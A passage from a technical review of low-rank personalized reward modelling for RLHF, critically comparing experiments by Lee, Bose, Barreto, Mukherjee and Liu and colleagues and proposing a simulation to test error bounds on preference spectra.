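| Bose and colleagues, PersonalLLM | 1,000 | 45 | chosen from 2 to 50 | at most 10 |
| Bose and colleagues, Reddit TL;DR | 20 | 100 or 150 | chosen from 2 to 50 | at most 20 |
| Bose and colleagues, PRISM | 643 | about 4 | chosen from 2 to 50 | unknown |
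| Liu, Wang and colleagues, Reddit TL;DR | 5 | 5,373 | 32 | unknown |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, three tasks | 2 groups | varies | 2 to 32 | at most 2 |

### Simulated users with exactly low-rank preferences

Lee and colleagues simulated users, each described by 20 random numbers, who chose among ten actions. The reward matrix had 20 rows, 29 columns and a true rank of 1, 3 or 5. They compared LoCo-RLHF with two baselines that estimate the whole matrix without a rank constraint, one with pessimistic policy selection and one without. Over 20 repetitions, LoCo-RLHF lost the least reward at every rank and almost none at rank 1, but its lead narrowed as the rank grew.

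Counting parameters explains much of this. Nine of the 29 features identify the action. The other 20 describe the prompt and have the same value for every action, so they cancel out of every comparison. That leaves a 20 × 9 matrix to learn. It has 180 free parameters without a rank constraint, 28 at rank 1, 78 at rank 3 and 120 at rank 5, so the constraint removes fewer parameters as the rank grows.

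The rank-1 problem is also easier because, in this construction, nine of the ten actions have identical rewards for any given user, so the policy only has to decide whether to take the tenth. Even the higher-rank matrices are close to rank 1. At rank 3 the singular values are about 5.96, 0.65 and 0.04, and at rank 5 the first direction still holds 98% of the energy. The fitted rank matches the true one in these comparisons, so they don't test misfit. Fitting a rank-1 model to the rank-5 population would have been a simple way to do that.

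Lee and colleagues ran a more realistic test on PersonalLLM, a benchmark in which ten existing reward models score eight language models' responses to each prompt. They used the ten scores as features and converted them into simulated users' rewards with a matrix built to be low-rank, as before, so again there was no tail. LoCo-RLHF beat both baselines at each rank. Adding irrelevant noise features made the baselines worse, while LoCo-RLHF stayed stable. This is expected from the parameter counts, because each extra feature adds r parameters to a rank-r model but adds one parameter per entry of the user description to an unconstrained model.

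Bose and colleagues also used PersonalLLM. Each simulated user's reward function was a random weighted average of the ten reward models, so the true rank is at most 10. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, as *LoRe* assumes. Each comparison paired the responses to a prompt that the user's reward function scored highest and lowest, and the user always chose the higher-scoring one. There were 1,000 training users and 1,000 new users, with nine comparisons for each new user.

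The baselines were a pooled model and two earlier personalization methods, VPL and PAL. VPL encodes a user's comparisons as a latent vector, and PAL represents each user as a mixture of prototype users. The baselines did not include a separate model fit to each user. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly, averaged over training users and new users.

| Method | Very diverse users | Moderately diverse | Near uniform |
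|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 86.4 | 87.5 | 93.2 |
| VPL | 86.5 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| PAL | 85.7 | 86.6 | 91.7 |
| LoRe | 93.8 | 94.1 | 96.0 |

LoRe's lead over the pooled model shrinks from 7.4 points to 2.8 as the users become more alike. This agrees with the earlier formulas, in which the error of pooling grows with the between-user variation B. It doesn't show how the spectrum's decay matters. Users' weights came from a Dirichlet distribution, and from the first column to the last their variance falls by about half, but in all three columns they vary equally in nine directions. (The spectrum of the rewards also depends on how closely the ten reward models agree, which is the same throughout.)

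*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto et al., 2025) comes closest to simulating a flat spectrum. It defines 13 features of a response, such as its length and number of adverbs, and each simulated user either likes or dislikes each feature, which gives 8,192 possible users. If the features were uncorrelated and on the same scale, all 13 directions would be equally strong, and a model with eight learned reward features would miss 38% of the energy. Length and the number of adverbs are surely correlated, so the actual spectrum is less flat.

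Barreto and colleagues fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on UltraFeedback, a dataset with 60,829 training examples. They found that the advantage of a model with reward features over a single reward model grew with the number of raters and with how much they disagreed. With 13 or more reward features, however, the model can represent every simulated user exactly. They caution that a model with too many reward features may effectively become a separate model for each rater.

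### Shared and separate reward models

Mukherjee and colleagues trained a single policy for two groups to maximise the reward of whichever group is worse off. Their baseline, MaxMin-RLHF, has the same aim but learns the two groups' rewards separately. In the first task, writing film reviews based on the IMDb dataset, the majority wants short reviews, while the minority wants positive reviews and, to a lesser extent, short ones. In the second, solving school mathematics problems from GSM8K, both groups want correct answers, but the majority prefers brief ones and the minority prefers detailed step-by-step reasoning.

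The next table gives the minority's average score. A policy trained on the true rewards scores 0.808 on IMDb and 0.415 on GSM8K.

| Minority's share of the data | IMDb, separate | IMDb, shared | GSM8K, separate | GSM8K, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
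| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

On IMDb, the shared model's lead falls from 0.097 to 0.052 as the minority supplies more data, and on GSM8K, separate models score higher from 15% minority data onwards. This looks like the predicted crossover, after which a group has enough data to do better without sharing. But random differences between training runs could account for some of it, because the GSM8K scores are erratic. The separate model does much worse with 5% minority data than with 1%, and the shared model gets slightly worse overall as the minority's data increase.

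These results are also hard to read as evidence about low rank. Two groups have only two reward vectors, so the true rank is at most 2. The shared layer had 2 directions on IMDb and 16 on GSM8K, enough to represent any pair of reward vectors. In a linear model with fixed features, the shared fit would then be identical to two separate fits, because two of the shared directions could be the two groups' own vectors. The minority's gain must therefore have come from something other than a limit on rank, perhaps from how gradient descent trains the extra layer.

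For the same reason, a lemma in the paper can't be right as stated. It implies that each group's error shrinks as the total amount of data grows, even if the minority has made only one comparison. The proof treats the error vectors of different groups as if they were one vector.

Mukherjee and colleagues varied the number of shared directions. On IMDb, 32 directions gave the minority its highest scores, while 2 gave the highest win rates against the policy trained on true rewards. On GSM8K with a 10% minority, 8 directions did best and 16 did nearly as well. Since no population had a rank above 2, these differences can't come from preferences that a low-rank approximation leaves out.

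In a third task, on dialogue, sharing raised the minority's average score from −0.038 to 0.017 when the minority supplied 1% of the data, but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329.

Liu, Wang and colleagues compared pooled, separate and shared models on data from real annotators. They took the five most active annotators in Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of choices between two summaries of a Reddit post, and held out 1,238 comparisons from each for testing. All the models add rank-32 updates to the weights of a pretrained network. The pooled model learns one update for all the annotators, the separate models learn one per annotator, and the shared models also learn one per annotator, but these updates have a common factor.

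One version of the shared model was trained from scratch, and two began with some pooled training. These two had higher average accuracy than both the pooled and the separate models on two base networks. On Llama-3 8B, the best version reached 74.65%, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. On GPT-J 6B, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. On Llama-3 8B, all three versions also beat the pooled and separate models for most of the five annotators.

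These differences are small for a test set of 6,190 comparisons. The standard error of each accuracy is about 0.6 points, or about 1.2 points for a single annotator. Two models tested on the same comparisons tend to make the same mistakes, so the difference between them is more certain than it would be if their errors were independent, but variation between training runs makes it less certain.

If rewards were linear in fixed features, the rewards of five annotators could never have a rank above 5, and a rank-32 model would impose no constraint. In this experiment the constraint applies inside the network. The five annotators share 32 directions in each weight matrix that the method adapts, whereas separate updates could use up to 160. Liu, Wang and colleagues kept the rank at 32 and reported no singular values, so nobody knows how large the tail is or whether the low-rank assumption was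 false for these annotators.

One would also expect a modest gain here whatever the tail, because sharing reduces the number of parameters by only 40% for a square weight matrix, and each annotator supplied thousands of comparisons. Starting with pooled training helped, which suggests that something like ridge shrinkage towards the pooled model may also be contributing.

### Real annotators with few comparisons

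The tests of *LoRe* on real people are closer to the setting that motivates low-rank models. For Reddit TL;DR, Bose and colleagues trained on 20 annotators and then gave the model 50 comparisons from each of 20 new ones. For PRISM, a dataset of live conversations with participants from 75 countries, they used 643 training users and 643 new users, with fewer than four comparisons per person on average. In the table below, the TL;DR columns show averages over training users and new users.

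| Method | TL;DR, 100 comparisons | TL;DR, 150 comparisons | PRISM, training users | PRISM, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 60.0 | 63.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 |
| VPL | 62.9 | 63.1 | 64.6 | 58.2 |
| PAL | 64.5 | 64.1 | 70.8 | 59.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6 | 66.5 | 71.0 | 71.0 |

*LoRe* did best in every column, which is surprising given its parameter count. It learns each shared reward function from 4,096 features, but the TL;DR training set had only 2,000 or 3,000 comparisons in total. Even the pooled model has more parameters than comparisons, and by that count every further reward function should add more error than it removes. *LoRe* probably did well anyway because the features are strongly correlated, which makes their effective number far smaller than 4,096.

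The PRISM result is harder to explain. Four comparisons provide very little information about a person's weights, yet *LoRe* predicted new users' choices ten points better than the pooled model. Part of the gain may come from learning a better reward for everybody rather than from personalization. Giving all users the average weights would separate the two effects.

The comparison with VPL and PAL also confounds the effect of low rank with that of model size. With ten shared reward functions and 1,000 users, *LoRe* has about 51,000 trainable parameters, while VPL and PAL each have about 2.4 million.

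Bose and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the number of reward functions in *LoRe* and the number of prototypes in PAL, each between 2 and 50. They report accuracy only at the chosen values, so the results don't show how accuracy depends on rank. As they increased the number of comparisons from new users, LoRe's accuracy rose steadily on all three datasets, while VPL's and PAL's hardly improved. The theory predicts that preferences outside the shared subspace should eventually stop this rise, but a few dozen comparisons would be too few to show it.

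### Why accuracy is weak evidence about the tail

Even a full plot of accuracy against rank would give little information about the tail. The next table shows why, using the earlier example of 50 directions, where direction j has energy 1/j² per user. The table assumes unlimited training data and normally distributed reward differences, and ignores that some users have stronger preferences than others.

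| Rank | Energy dropped per user | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 65.6% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 69.0% |
| 8 | 0.10 | 69.8% |
| 50 | 0 | 70.5% |

A model given every user's true rewards still gets 29.5% of choices wrong, because people choose somewhat randomly when two responses are close in value. Dropping 46 of the 50 directions raises the error by only 1.5 percentage points, about the difference between the best two methods on Llama-3. If annotators clicked at random 7% of the time, the first model's error would also rise by about 1.5 points, so an accuracy of 69% could reflect either preferences in the dropped directions or careless annotators.

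A 1.5-point difference between the rank-4 model and the perfect model is almost impossible to measure for one person. The two models disagree on about 11% of comparisons, so that person would need to supply about 2,000 held-out comparisons before the difference reached two standard errors.

Training on few comparisons adds another ambiguity. With 100 comparisons per user in this example, the first-order error is lowest at rank 4. It would also be lowest there if the population had only the first five directions. So finding the best performance at a low rank is not evidence that the true rank is low.

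Accuracy also doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. Bose and colleagues count a prediction as correct if the reward difference has the right sign, so their measure can't show the shrinkage that dropped directions cause. Comparing log loss before and after rescaling each user's rewards would show it.

Average accuracy also depends very little on the lone dissenter in the 99-to-1 population. If predictions for that person become no better than coin flips, average accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point.

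Lee et al. and Mukherjee et al. avoid some of these problems by scoring policies against known rewards instead of noisy choices. A test of the bounds could do the same, but with populations whose preferences are not exactly low-rank.

### An experiment that would test the bounds

Such an experiment could use real prompts and responses with simulated users. The responses' embeddings would first be reduced to, say, 50 uncorrelated features of equal variance. Several populations of 200 users would then be created with the same between-user variation but different spectra, and their choices simulated with the Bradley–Terry model. Because the true reward vectors are known, the squared error of each user's fitted vector can be computed without label noise.

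Suppose there are three populations. In each, all users share one direction with a weight of 1, and their disagreements have a total energy of 0.625 per user, as in the 1/j² example. In the first population, the disagreements lie along three equally strong directions, so the rank is exactly 4. In the second, they follow 1/j² from the second direction on. In the third, they spread evenly over the other 49 directions. With τ = 4, the first-order formulas predict the following errors, with the best rank in brackets.

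| Comparisons per user | Pooled | Separate | Ridge | Rank exactly 4 | 1/j² | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | 2.0 | 0.49 | 0.20 (4) | 0.40 (4) | 0.67 (1) |
| 400 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.05 (4) | 0.19 (9) | 0.50 (50) |
| 1,600 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.01 (4) | 0.09 (19) | 0.13 (50) |

The predicted errors of pooling, separate fits and ridge shrinkage depend only on the total variation, not on the shape of the spectrum. Any difference between the last three columns is therefore due to the spectrum's shape. At 100 comparisons, the best rank is 4 in both of the first two populations. At 1,600, it is still 4 in one but 19 in the other, so the experiment has to vary the number of comparisons. A model that stays at rank 4 should level off at an error of about 0.20 in the second population and 0.59 in the third.

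The predictions for separate fits at 100 comparisons are rough, and a real run would need a small penalty to keep those fits finite. The experiment should also include estimators that allow individual deviations, such as ARMUL, because they are likely to do well in all three populations.

A variation of the simulation could test whether the tail sum or the tail energy governs the error for choice data. It would compare a tail of 49 singular values of 1/7 with a tail of one singular value of 1. Both have an energy of 1, but their sums are 7 and 1. If a nuclear-norm penalty removes everything below a threshold of 2, the tail-sum bound allows seven times as much error from the first tail as from the second, while a tail-energy bound would allow the same error from both. Roughly equal errors in the simulation would suggest that the existing theorems for choice data overstate the error from many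 faint preferences.

The results should include the error for each user, or at least the average error for the 5% of users with the largest errors. Since the singular values alone don't determine these errors, the experimenters could also keep those values fixed and change only which users hold the unusual preferences.

Measuring the average error on new users takes a separate test with many people whose comparisons were not used to learn the subspace. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between a given model's measured loss and its true average loss over a population. For a fixed number of raters, the bound levels off as each rater makes more comparisons. For a fixed total number of comparisons, it is smallest when each comes from a newly drawn rater. Measuring the error for a particular user still takes many comparisons from that user.

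Data from real annotators could then show which of the simulated spectra is most realistic. The 40 Reddit TL;DR annotators selected by Bose and colleagues averaged about 4,000 comparisons each. One could use half of these comparisons to fit a separate 50-feature reward model to each annotator, then stack the fitted weights in a matrix and compute its singular values. Under Gavish and Donoho's idealised noise model, a population with a 1/j² spectrum would have about 20 directions strong enough to detect.
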